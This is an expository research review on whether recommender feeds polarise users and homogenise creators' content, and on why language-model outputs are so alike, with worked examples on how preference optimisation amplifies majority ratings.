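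These models assume that people like content they agree with and that their opinions move towards what they see. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that people also engage with content that offends or enrages them. A system designed to increase engagement might then show users their opponents' views, and angry users might move away from those views.

### How closed are real feeds?

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, used data on all active adult Facebook users in the United States in the summer of 2020. For the median user, 50.4 per cent of feed content came from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning, 14.7 per cent from sources with the opposite leaning, and the rest from sources in between.

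About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources, and slightly more than a fifth got less than a quarter. Complete echo chambers were therefore uncommon, but one-sided feeds were fairly common. Most of this content was not about politics, which made up about 7 per cent of what the median user saw. The researchers classified sources rather than individual posts, so a recipe from a conservative friend counted as conservative content.

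The ranking algorithm was not the main reason for this one-sidedness. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports on an experiment that gave some Facebook users a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. Like-minded sources supplied 48.1 per cent of their content, compared with 53.7 per cent for users who kept the algorithm. Opposing sources also supplied slightly less, 18.7 per cent compared with 20.7 per cent. Most of the like-minded content remained, presumably because people had chosen like-minded friends, pages and groups.

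### The Meta experiments of 2020

That experiment was part of a collaboration between academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. The outside academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. Iyer quotes the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, who thought the studies were rigorous but said that Meta had influenced the research agenda.

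In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

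The participants' attitudes did not change significantly. The researchers measured political knowledge, polarisation on issues and affective polarisation, the difference between how people feel about their own party and the other one.

Nyhan and colleagues tested the echo-chamber account more directly. They kept Facebook's algorithm but moved posts from like-minded sources further down the feed for about half of 23,377 users for three months. In these users' feeds, the share of content from like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent, while the share from opposing sources rose from 20.7 to 27.9 per cent. The users became more likely to react to each like-minded post they saw and less likely to react to each opposing post.

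The change had no measurable effect on eight sets of attitudes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and how consistently people held their own side's views. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. An effect of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile, so this is good evidence against a large change in these attitudes over three months.

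The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of using Facebook for years. Participants had formed their opinions and chosen their friends long before it began, and many people's views are hard to change during a presidential election. An effect that builds up over a decade could also be too small to detect after three months.

The experiments also changed the feeds of individuals rather than whole communities. As Iyer notes, people with a chronological feed still saw posts by friends with an algorithmic feed, which may have influenced what those friends posted. If recommendations affect opinion mainly through what groups of friends discuss, experiments that change individual feeds will miss much of the effect.

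Reducing people's exposure to like-minded content may not simply have the opposite effect to increasing it. Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce it for ethical reasons, and they caution that increasing it might have made people more polarised.

### Switching X's algorithm on

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. In the summer of 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers paid 4,965 active users in the United States to use one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and some of them were assigned to the algorithmic one.

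Switching the algorithmic feed off had no significant effect on political attitudes, which agrees with the Meta results. Switching it on made political opinions more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on an overall index. For example, 25.2 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither switch affected party identification or affective polarisation.

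The researchers also collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. The algorithmic feed contained more entertainment, more posts by political activists and more conservative content. News organisations accounted for 11.3 per cent of its posts, compared with 26.7 per cent in the chronological feed.

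People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists. Users continue to see the accounts they found through the algorithm even in a chronological feed, which could explain why switching it off had no effect. If so, the Meta experiments could have found no effect even though the algorithm had influenced people earlier.

Another possible explanation is that users who began with the chronological feed react differently from others, since they had chosen it over the default algorithmic feed. The researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and education, but could not rule out differences in personality. The findings about switching the algorithmic feed on also come from only about 1,200 people, on one platform and at one time.

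The short period may also explain the absence of an effect on party feeling. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities. However, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) found that changing the position of hostile political posts in X's feed affected such feelings within a short experiment.

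These experiments mainly compare group averages, which do not show whether people have become more alike. An average can shift because everyone changes by the same amount, which leaves their differences intact, or because only some people change.

The algorithm on X may have made the feeds of Democrats slightly more like those of Republicans and Independents overall, while making the two groups' opinions less alike. It raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent for Democrats, and from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent for Republicans and Independents, which narrowed the gap between them from 47 to about 45 percentage points. But it also showed each group more posts by activists from its own side. The change in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed, but the sample was too small to establish this difference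 reliably.

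## Do creators who compete for recommendation end up making the same content?

In the simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, shoppers and listeners choose from a fixed set of products and artists, but real creators can change what they make once they learn what a recommender system promotes. In 2013, the website Upworthy filled Facebook feeds with long, teasing headlines because Facebook's algorithm favoured posts that drew many clicks. Facebook then gave more weight to other reactions, and Upworthy's business faltered, as Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) recount in *The evolution of online news headlines*.

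In 1929, the economist Harold Hotelling gave a reason to expect competitors to become alike. Suppose two video makers each choose a position on a scale from 0 (serious) to 100 (silly). Viewers are spread evenly along the scale and watch whichever maker is closer to their taste. If the makers choose 25 and 75, each gets half the viewers. But the first can move to 74 and get every viewer below 74.5. The second can respond in the same way, and they stop moving only when both are at 50.

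### Choosing genre and quality

Hotelling's scale has one dimension, and moving along it costs nothing. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, let creators choose both the genre and the quality of a work. Users and works again have lists of numbers, u and p, this time with none below zero, and each user sees the work with the highest value of u · p. The direction of p is the work's genre and its length, |p|, is its quality. Each creator makes one work and earns

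profit = number of users who are shown the work − |p|^β

The number β, which is at least 1, sets how steeply costs rise with quality. Doubling the quality doubles the cost if β = 1 and multiplies it by 16 if β = 4.

No fixed set of works is stable in this game, because a creator who ties with a rival can win by making something slightly better. Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore study equilibria in which each creator picks at random from a range of works and none could expect to earn more by choosing differently. Creators specialise if the range includes several genres, but if it includes only one, their works differ only in quality.

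### Two groups with different tastes

Suppose half the users care only about comedy, so u = (1, 0), and half care only about drama, so u = (0, 1). A film at (1, 0) gives comedy fans a value of 1 and costs 1. A film at (1, 1) gives both groups a value of 1, but its quality is √2, so it costs (√2)^β, which is 1.41 if β = 1, 2 if β = 2 and 4 if β = 4. At β = 1, one film for both groups costs less than two separate films, which cost 2 in total, and creators all make the same blend. At β = 4, the blend costs twice as much as two separate films, and creators specialise.

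The tipping point is β = 2 for these two groups. For two equally large groups whose tastes are at an angle θ to each other, it is

β* = 2 / (1 − cos θ)

β* is 2 at 90 degrees, as in the example, 4 at 60 degrees, and about 15 at 30 degrees. When the groups are more alike, it is easier to please both at once, so costs must rise more steeply before creators specialise.

The general condition covers any number of users. Each possible work of quality 1 has a list of its values to each user, with each value raised to the power β. The product of a list is all its numbers multiplied together. A single-genre equilibrium exists only if no average of several lists has a higher product than the best single list. With β = 4, the best blend for the comedy and drama fans has a value of 0.71 to each group, which becomes 0.25 when raised to the fourth power, so the product is 0.0625. Averaging the lists for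 a pure comedy and a pure drama gives 0.5 for each group and a product of 0.25, so creators specialise. The number of creators does not affect the result.

Creators who specialise in this sense may still mix the two genres. With only two creators and β above 2, their works at equilibrium cover every mixture from pure comedy to pure drama, and about 71 per cent fall in the middle half of that range. Creators settle into pure comedy and pure drama only as their number grows without limit. If the two groups' tastes overlap, even then each genre has some appeal to both groups.

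Creators also gain from specialising. When they all make the same genre, competition drives their profits to zero. With two creators, one fan of each kind and β = 4, creators who specialise each spend 0.5 and win one user on average, leaving a profit of 0.5. Jagadeesan and colleagues caution that weaker competition may also lower quality.

The researchers used film ratings by 943 people to estimate how varied real tastes are. When they described each person with more numbers, the estimated tipping point for specialisation generally fell, so a platform with a more detailed picture of its users may encourage more specialisation. But the data don't include what films cost to make, so they cannot show which side of the tipping point real film-makers are on.

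### Rewarding engagement

Creators want their content to be shown to users, but they also benefit when users watch for longer or respond. *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024) models a creator's benefit from each user as the chance that the user sees the content multiplied by how well it matches the user's tastes. Creators in the model have no production costs, but must divide a fixed budget of 1 among the features that users care about.

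One proof shows that, under fairly mild conditions, each creator concentrates on a single feature in equilibrium. Suppose a platform has one comedy fan and one drama fan, and two creators already make pure comedy and pure drama. The system shows each fan a work with a probability proportional to its match with that fan. A third creator who makes half comedy and half drama has a one-in-three chance of reaching each fan and a match of 0.5 with both, for a total reward of 2 × 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.33. If the third creator makes pure comedy instead, the chance of reaching the comedy fan is one in two and the match is 1, for a reward of 0.5. A better match raises the reward by increasing both the chance of being shown and the engagement that follows.

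Creators who each concentrate on one feature may still all choose the same one. If the system serves content almost at random, they have no reason to avoid their rivals, and all of them choose the feature with the widest appeal. If it nearly always shows each user the best match, a creator can do better with a less popular feature that few others cover. In a simpler case, where each user likes only one kind of content and the system serves content in proportion to its match, the share of creators making each kind equals the share of users who want it. If 60 per cent of users want comedy, 30 per cent music and 10 per cent cooking, then out of 100 creators, 60 make comedy, 30 music and 10 cooking.

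In simulations with 100 creators and the same film ratings, Acharya and colleagues found that creators made uniform content when the system recommended almost at random, and specialised most when it kept closely to each user's best match. In this model, showing users more random content removes creators' reward for being different.

Acharya and colleagues contrast their result with that of Hron and colleagues, in whose model all creators make the same content, aimed at the average user. The models differ in several ways, including how creators are rewarded and how hard it is to combine features. Hron and colleagues limit a work's length, using the same measure as Jagadeesan and colleagues, so a work split evenly between two features can score 0.71 on both. Under Acharya and colleagues' fixed budget, it scores only 0.5 on both, which makes broad appeal harder to achieve. Creators are therefore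 more likely to make the same content when users have similar tastes, when one work can easily please many people, or when recommendations depend little on how well a work matches a user's tastes.

These models assume that the platform knows users' tastes. In *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025), the platform has only an estimate of them, and in every equilibrium some creators make exactly what the estimate predicts a user will like. If the estimate is wrong, these creators adapt to the platform's error.

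Creators may also keep changing their content indefinitely. *On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games* (Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz, 2025) models creators who divide a fixed amount of attention among topics, with the top-ranked creator winning each topic. With two creators and three topics, if one creator covers all three equally, the other can win two of them by giving half its attention to each. The first can then win two by giving 60% to one of those topics and 40% to the neglected one. Whatever one creator chooses, the other can beat it, so an apparent trend towards one topic may only be a stage in a cycle, although changes to the ranking can stop the cycle.

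### Topics on YouTube

The best evidence on creators' choice of topics comes from a change in advertising on YouTube. Viewers pay nothing for most videos, so Hotelling's argument suggests that YouTubers should choose similar topics. But viewers dislike ad breaks, which therefore work like a price. A YouTuber who adds more ad breaks to an ordinary make-up tutorial risks losing viewers to a similar tutorial with fewer.

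YouTube allowed only one ad break in videos under ten minutes and any number in longer ones. Few creators knew this until November 2015, when YouTube introduced a new tool for placing ads. *Advertising and Content Differentiation* (Kerkhof, 2024) used data on more than 15,000 German YouTubers and over a million videos. It compared creators whose videos were already close to ten minutes, who could therefore easily add more breaks, with creators whose videos were much shorter.

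Kerkhof counted a video as mainstream if it had at least one keyword among the most-viewed 1 per cent in its category that month. *Werbung und Themenvielfalt auf YouTube*, a German account of the research, reports that the option of more ad breaks reduced the share of mainstream videos by 22.6 percentage points, from an average of about 45 per cent. The journal article gives a reduction of about 20 points. The number of competing videos also fell by about half.

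Kerkhof's study is good evidence that competition can lead creators to make different content from one another, and that how creators earn money affects what they make. It is weaker evidence about recommendations, because the study did not vary them. Kerkhof also relied on keywords chosen by the creators, who may have changed how they labelled their videos as well as what was in them.

Creators can cover more varied topics while their formats become more alike. In Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm*, an executive at a video network calls 10 to 16 minutes the "sweet spot" for YouTube videos. But this is one person's impression, and the article's examples do not show how common videos of that length are.

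### Songs and headlines

Song length has been measured better. According to Chartmetric's *Why Songs Seem Shorter*, the average song in Spotify's charts lasted about 3 minutes in 2024, 30 seconds less than in 2019. The way Spotify pays for plays may be partly responsible. It counts any play of more than 30 seconds, however long the song is, so two short songs can earn more than one long one.

The average length of songs on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, fell by 40 seconds as streaming and recommender systems arrived, but other changes could have contributed. To estimate the effect of recommendations, Schnidman (2026), in *Playing to the Algorithm*, built a model of listeners, Spotify and record labels using listening data from 2018. When random recommendations replaced Spotify's in the model, new songs were only 8 seconds longer on average.

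Schnidman could not observe Spotify's ranking directly, so inferred what it favours from which songs people played to the end. People are more likely to finish a short song, so this method may exaggerate the system's preference for short songs. Schnidman concludes that recommendations have reduced the variety of music, but have also led to more songs and made listeners about 2 per cent better off than random recommendations would have. The change in average length is not itself evidence of less variety, since songs could still differ from one another as much as before.

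Research on headlines has the same limitation. Nickl and colleagues analysed about 40 million headlines from English-language news outlets over two decades. Headlines became longer and more negative, and more of them contained verbs, pronouns and words such as "why" and "how". The trend appeared in outlets that differed in political leaning and quality. News headlines became more like Upworthy's, but the researchers did not measure whether outlets became more like one another.

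They also caution that they cannot identify the cause from their data. Many outlets test several headlines and keep the one that gets the most clicks, which would favour an eye-catching style. But websites have more room than printed pages, so headlines might have grown longer without any competition for clicks.

Studies that do measure similarity in music disagree, partly because they measure different things. In *Decoding Musical Evolution Through Network Science* (2025), Di Marco, Loru and colleagues analysed the note sequences of about 20,000 pieces from nearly four centuries. Classical music and jazz became simpler, approaching the level of newer genres such as pop and rock, whose complexity stayed about the same. The researchers link this to streaming platforms but did not test the link, and classical music began to get simpler long before streaming.

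Parmer and Ahn (2019), in *Evolution of the Informational Complexity of Contemporary Western Music*, found that popular songs were no more alike in pitch or rhythm in 2010 than 50 years earlier, but had become more alike in loudness. Their data end before streaming became widespread. *The evolution of inharmonicity and noisiness in contemporary popular music* (2024) disputes, at least for inharmonicity and noisiness, an earlier finding that the range of sounds in popular music had narrowed.

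### The spread of short vertical video

Short vertical video is a clear case of convergence in format. Vine popularised six-second looping videos after its launch in 2013, but closed in 2017. TikTok then built its app around a feed that selected short videos mainly by users' behaviour rather than by the accounts they followed. Instagram responded with Reels in 2020 and YouTube with Shorts. Snapchat later combined its short videos and users' Stories in one feed, and news organisations such as the BBC set up teams to make videos for TikTok.

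Here the platforms copied one another first, and creators then adapted to the feeds. Some evidence suggests that audiences reward familiar videos within this format. *Modeling Engagement with Brand and Organizational TikTok Videos Using Machine-Assisted Theory-Ensemble Annotation* (2026) compared videos by Estonian brands and organisations on 75 features, such as humour, filters and the use of original speech. Videos that shared about 6.5 percentage points more of their features with the most common profile received about 33 per cent more likes than expected from their age and the account's follower count. This is a correlation, and some features may have become common because they were already popular. The result also doesn't show that the brands became more alike.

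Creators can use the same format and still make varied content. Suppose a platform has ten equally common topics, each split evenly between long horizontal videos and short vertical ones. If every creator switches to short vertical videos, the effective number of formats falls from 2 to 1, but the effective number of topics remains 10. Topics would become less varied only if creators dropped some that suited the new format badly, such as long interviews.

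Research on the variety of online video is at an early stage. *TubeCensus* (2026) grouped 577,624 YouTube channels by their descriptions and found many distinct genres and niches, but it does not show whether channels are becoming more alike. *A Multimodal Framework for Measuring Creator Communication on Short-Form Video* (2026) analysed the speech, images and other details of every video by sixteen TikTok creators, and found two types, news commentators and entertainers. The content and emotional intensity of their videos changed sharply after the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. Creators can therefore change together in response to news events, and a study of convergence would have to separate such changes from the effects of the platform.

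## How alike are the outputs of language models?

Language models answer without seeing one another's text, unlike creators, who can watch what their rivals make. One model may still repeat itself, different models may give the same answers, and models as a group may vary less than people do. Testing each of these claims requires a different baseline.

### The Artificial Hivemind results

Jiang and colleagues began with 37,426 messages that people had sent to GPT-4. They used another model to sort the messages and found 26,070 open-ended queries, which have many good answers. They named this dataset Infinity-Chat. About 58 per cent of the queries asked for creative content and 15 per cent asked for ideas. Their paper won an award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026).

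The researchers tested more than 70 models and described 25 in detail, including versions of GPT-4o from November 2024 and Qwen-Max from January 2025. Each model answered 100 of the queries 50 times each. For each model and query, they averaged the cosine similarity of all pairs of answers, and this average exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Their baseline was random pairs of answers to different queries, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

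Different models also gave similar answers to the same query. The average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

Jiang and colleagues also checked how easy it was to tell the models apart. For each query, they took the 50 most similar answers out of all 1,250 and counted how many models had written them. If every model had its own distinctive answer, all 50 would come from one model, but on average they came from about eight.

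### Two clusters or many?

Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined these results in September 2026. They collected answers from 15 newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models.

The figure of eight models is hard to interpret without knowing how many models complete mixing would give. If answers carried no trace of the model that wrote them, a random set of 50 would include none from a given model about 12 per cent of the time, so it would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is closer to one than to 22, so the models overlap but remain partly distinguishable.

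The original paper reported that metaphors about time formed two clusters, one around rivers and a smaller one around weaving. It based this on a flat map of the embeddings. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, such maps captured only 25 to 41 per cent of the variation between answers. Methods that used the full embeddings found many more groups. One found between 22 and 41 for each of 12 topics, and another found between 6 and 17. None of these methods found just two, although the number depends on the method's settings.

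More clusters do not necessarily mean much more variety, because one metaphor for time dominates the models' answers and many others are rare. An AI model labelled the original answers by what they compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90.2 per cent of them and weaving in only 3.3 per cent. Rivers were again by far the most common comparison in the newer models' answers, followed by sculptors (18.4 per cent) and weavers (13.6 per cent). Among the 617 newer answers that offered only one metaphor, 85.1 per cent used a river, and the effective number of comparisons was 1.86.

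Time was also an unusually favourable example for the original argument. It produced more similar answers within each model than any of the other 11 topics, which included love, ambition and food.

### How much similarity is left?

Two answers to the same prompt can have a similarity score of about 0.70 even when they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 per cent of such pairs scored above 0.8 when an AI model identified the ideas, and 32 per cent did when a clustering method separated them. In the original study, at least 61 per cent of all same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8. This is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas, so some of the similarity remains under that stricter baseline.

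The newer models' answers were also about as repetitive as those of the original models, with an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model. The dispute is mainly about what this number means, since it is not the proportion of ideas that two answers share.

Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a human group might also favour that metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but suspected that AI had written most of them and did not use them.

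### One-word answers

One way to avoid the problems with embeddings is to ask for a single word and count exact matches. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, used 96 such requests, such as "Name a tree", and gave each to most models eight times in separate conversations. The first versions covered 44 models, and the October 2026 version covers 105, from GPT-3.5 to recent models such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

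Oak made up 95 per cent of the trees that language models named, hammer 95 per cent of the tools and rose 92 per cent of the flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word accounted for at least 80 per cent of the answers. The median share for the most common word in a category was 58 per cent. Some categories were much more varied, such as virtues, where the most common answer, honesty, made up only 23 per cent. When asked simply to pick a word, models chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time.

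The models were not just choosing the most common English word that fitted. Only 14 categories had a top answer that was also the most common English word among the answers given. Small or unusual models do not explain the agreement either, because the 87 models from major developers agreed slightly more than the whole group. Even models that did not give the top answer often gave the same alternative. For example, mustard made up 91 per cent of the condiment answers other than ketchup.

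Parikh also scored how unusual each model's answers were. The score for an answer is approximately

s = −log₂ p

where p is the answer's share among all the other models' answers. An answer that half of them give scores 1 bit, and one that a quarter give scores 2 bits. Average scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, so some models are much less conventional than others. Settings matter too. Of 25 models whose step-by-step reasoning users can switch off, 22 gave more conventional answers with their default settings than with reasoning off.

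Most of this agreement remained when Parikh removed the one-word limit. Oak still came first in 95 per cent of answers. The limit did affect some names. Picasso was the favourite painter in one-word answers, but Vincent van Gogh was the favourite when models could use more words.

### Comparisons with people

For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models with American students from a study done around 2004. The students listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used the first one each gave. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the students'. For example, only 31 per cent of students named oak first when listing trees.

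The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. One exception was countries, where 66 per cent of the students named the United States, their own country. The models also rarely gave some answers that many people give. Fourteen per cent of students named orange as their first fruit, but it appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers.

This comparison counts several answers from each model but one from each student, so Parikh repeated it with one vote per model in the 14 categories with full data. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for students. The tasks still differed slightly, but the students were a fairly uniform group, so a broader sample of people would probably have varied more.

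Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave people and models the same creativity tests. Their main comparison used 102 people and seven 2024-generation models by different developers, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. Participants had to suggest unusual uses for objects such as a fork, produce a chain of words in which each follows from the last, and list ten words as unrelated to each other as possible.

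The researchers measured the average distance between two people's answers and between two models' answers, where distance is one minus cosine similarity:

| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Models were about as original as people when judged one at a time, scoring slightly higher on two tests and lower on the third. The difference between models and people appeared only when the researchers compared the answers with one another. Answers from five models in the Llama family varied about as much as answers from models by different companies.

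Length could distort comparisons of this kind, because models often write more than people. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. With one embedding model, average similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150 words. Length also affected the scores from a second model, but hardly changed those from a third. Liu and Shu did not test the data from *Artificial Hivemind*, so the size of any effect there is unknown.

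Wenger and Kenett had noticed the problem in their own data and reworded their prompt until models gave shorter answers. They also ran a comparison limited to one-word uses for objects. The average distance was then 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, a gap about half as large as before.

### Comparisons with web search

Lists of trees and uses for a fork give little evidence about factual topics. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 about 155 topics, such as democracy, nuclear weapons and K-pop. For each topic, they used 200 differently worded requests, such as a request for an essay. They split the answers into 70 million claims, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated an effective number of claims for each model.

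The baseline was up to 40 of the top Google results for each topic, collected on 1 January 2026. Every model produced a narrower range of claims than these pages. GPT-5 came closest, with an average effective number of 2,621 compared with 3,110 for the search results, which were therefore 18.7 per cent more diverse. Models produced more varied claims when they could draw on web pages, and large models produced less varied claims than small ones.

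The comparison shows what readers may miss if they ask one model instead of searching. It does not show that a model is narrower than one person, because forty web pages usually have many authors. The view readers get may also depend on language. For five of the eight countries tested, the models' English answers about that country matched the English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language Wikipedia.

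*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) also found that, in two domains, leading models often gave only a small, standard selection of the many valid answers.

### Which ideas become rarer?

An overall diversity score does not show which topics are missing from models' answers. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) tracked individual topics in eight families of openly available models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. They used each family's base model, before post-training, as the baseline. They asked for the best or most promising solution to climate change in 64 wordings, 50 times each, and sorted the answers' keywords into 48 topics.

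The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high for the large post-trained models as for the smaller base models. If a smaller base model mentioned it in 10 per cent of answers, a large post-trained model would mention it in about 83 per cent. Social and political approaches and alternative economic systems became rarer. In a second test, on poverty and homelessness, universal basic income became more common and landlord reform less common.

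The pattern varied by generation. Nuclear energy also became rarer in the answers of the post-trained open models, but it was much more common in those of cheaper versions of leading models from early 2026, such as GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast.

Some narrowing is to be expected, because most people who ask for the best solution in one sentence do not want a random selection of possible solutions. Base models also do not represent public opinion. But the same topics became rarer across several model families, so users who switch between these models would often miss the same ideas.

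### Are models becoming more alike?

Wright and colleagues found that newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones, except in the Qwen family. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 to find uses for objects and to answer the 100 queries from Infinity-Chat, then compared models that different companies released around the same time.

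The average distance between models' lists of uses fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the Infinity-Chat queries, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues did not control for length and treated each list as one text. If newer models write longer lists, this may explain part of the larger fall.

Both trends could be real, because Wright and colleagues measured variety within each model and Patel and colleagues measured differences between models. Suppose two models each make two claims about a topic, with none in common. If their successors both make the same three claims, each model's output has become more varied, but the number of distinct claims across both models has fallen from four to three.

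Parikh found no clear trend across all developers when comparing models of similar size. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over successive releases, while several recent Claude models became less so.

### Which claim has the best support?

The evidence is strongest that different models give similar answers, at least when the answers are short. The census shows this without using embeddings, across 105 models, including recent ones. It also implies repetition within models, since a word can make up 95 per cent of all answers only if nearly every model keeps choosing it. For longer answers, repetition within a model is well documented, but similarity scores make the answers seem to contain fewer ideas than they do.

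Models' outputs also varied less than people's in the two studies that compared them directly. But those studies used word lists and creativity tests, and neither collected human answers to the everyday requests in Infinity-Chat. It is therefore still uncertain how much less varied models' ordinary writing is than people's.

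## Why does training narrow what a language model says?

Post-training makes a model's answers more useful but tends to make them less varied. Supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning can all contribute, and researchers disagree about how likely the base model already was to give the answers that come to dominate. The effect of preference optimisation is the easiest to calculate, because a formula describes the model that perfect optimisation would produce.

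### How preference optimisation amplifies a majority

Developers usually begin with a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning, which they call the reference model. In RLHF, they adjust a copy of it to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reward is a number that predicts how much raters will like an answer. The symbol π stands for the new model's probabilities and π_ref for the reference model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities become more different. The number β sets how heavily this difference is penalised. The penalty discourages the model from exploiting flaws in the reward and should also help to maintain variety, as Raheja and Pochhi explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). DPO has the same optimum as this objective.

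Developers estimate rewards from raters' choices between pairs of answers. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If 80 per cent of raters prefer A, its reward must be higher than B's by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the best possible model for a choice between two answers. If a share p of raters prefer answer y, then

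π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p^(1/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability and β is 0.1, so that 1/β is 10. If raters split 80–20 in favour of A, the odds of A become (0.8/0.2)¹⁰ = 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. If they split 55–45, the odds are (0.55/0.45)¹⁰, or about 7.4 to one, and the model gives A 88 per cent of the time and B 12 per cent.

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, even a 55–45 split among raters would become about 500 million to one in the model. The model would match the raters' proportions only if β were 1.

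The penalty does little to prevent this because β is small. In the 80–20 case, a model that goes from giving A half the time to always giving it gains about 0.69 in average reward. Its divergence from the reference model also rises by about 0.69, but the penalty is β times that, or about 0.07.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that it comes from maximising the average reward and that the penalty only opposes it. The formula supports the second view in one respect, because with no penalty the best model would always give the single answer with the highest reward. But β controls both how closely the model follows the reference model and how widely it spreads its answers, so developers who lower β to let ratings change the model also lose variety. Slocum and colleagues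 propose controlling the two separately.

### What the formula leaves out

We should not expect to measure odds of a million to one in a real chatbot, because the formula describes the end point of perfect training and developers usually stop well before that. Raters also see only a tiny fraction of the answers a model could give, so the reward for all the others is an estimate.

The Bradley–Terry model simplifies preferences by placing all answers on one scale of quality. But people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because they judge each pair by a different criterion. Raters also differ, and Raheja and Pochhi note that pairwise choices cannot reveal what different groups of raters want.

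Amplifying the majority can also be useful. In the HH-RLHF dataset, which Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time, and much of this disagreement may be random error. If 80 per cent of raters correctly identify the better answer and 20 per cent make a mistake, the model should give the better answer nearly every time. But if the question is how to reduce income inequality, the 20 per cent may hold a different opinion, and the ratings would look the same as if they had made a mistake.

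Raters may also disagree because the choice matters little to them. They may split almost evenly between two synonyms, for example. An exact tie would leave the reference model's proportions unchanged, but a slight preference for one word would grow as in the 55–45 example.

### Typicality bias

So far, the examples have assumed an indifferent reference model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters tend to favour the answers that a base model already finds most likely. They base this on psychological research showing that people like things they have met before and find text more truthful when it is easy to read. They write the reward as

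r = true quality + α × log π_ref(y)

Here π_ref is the base model's probability for the answer, used to measure how typical the text is. If α is above zero, raters have a typicality bias.

To test for this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and measured each answer's likelihood under two base models. Raters considered the more typical answers more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, both clearly above zero.

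With this reward, the best possible model is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

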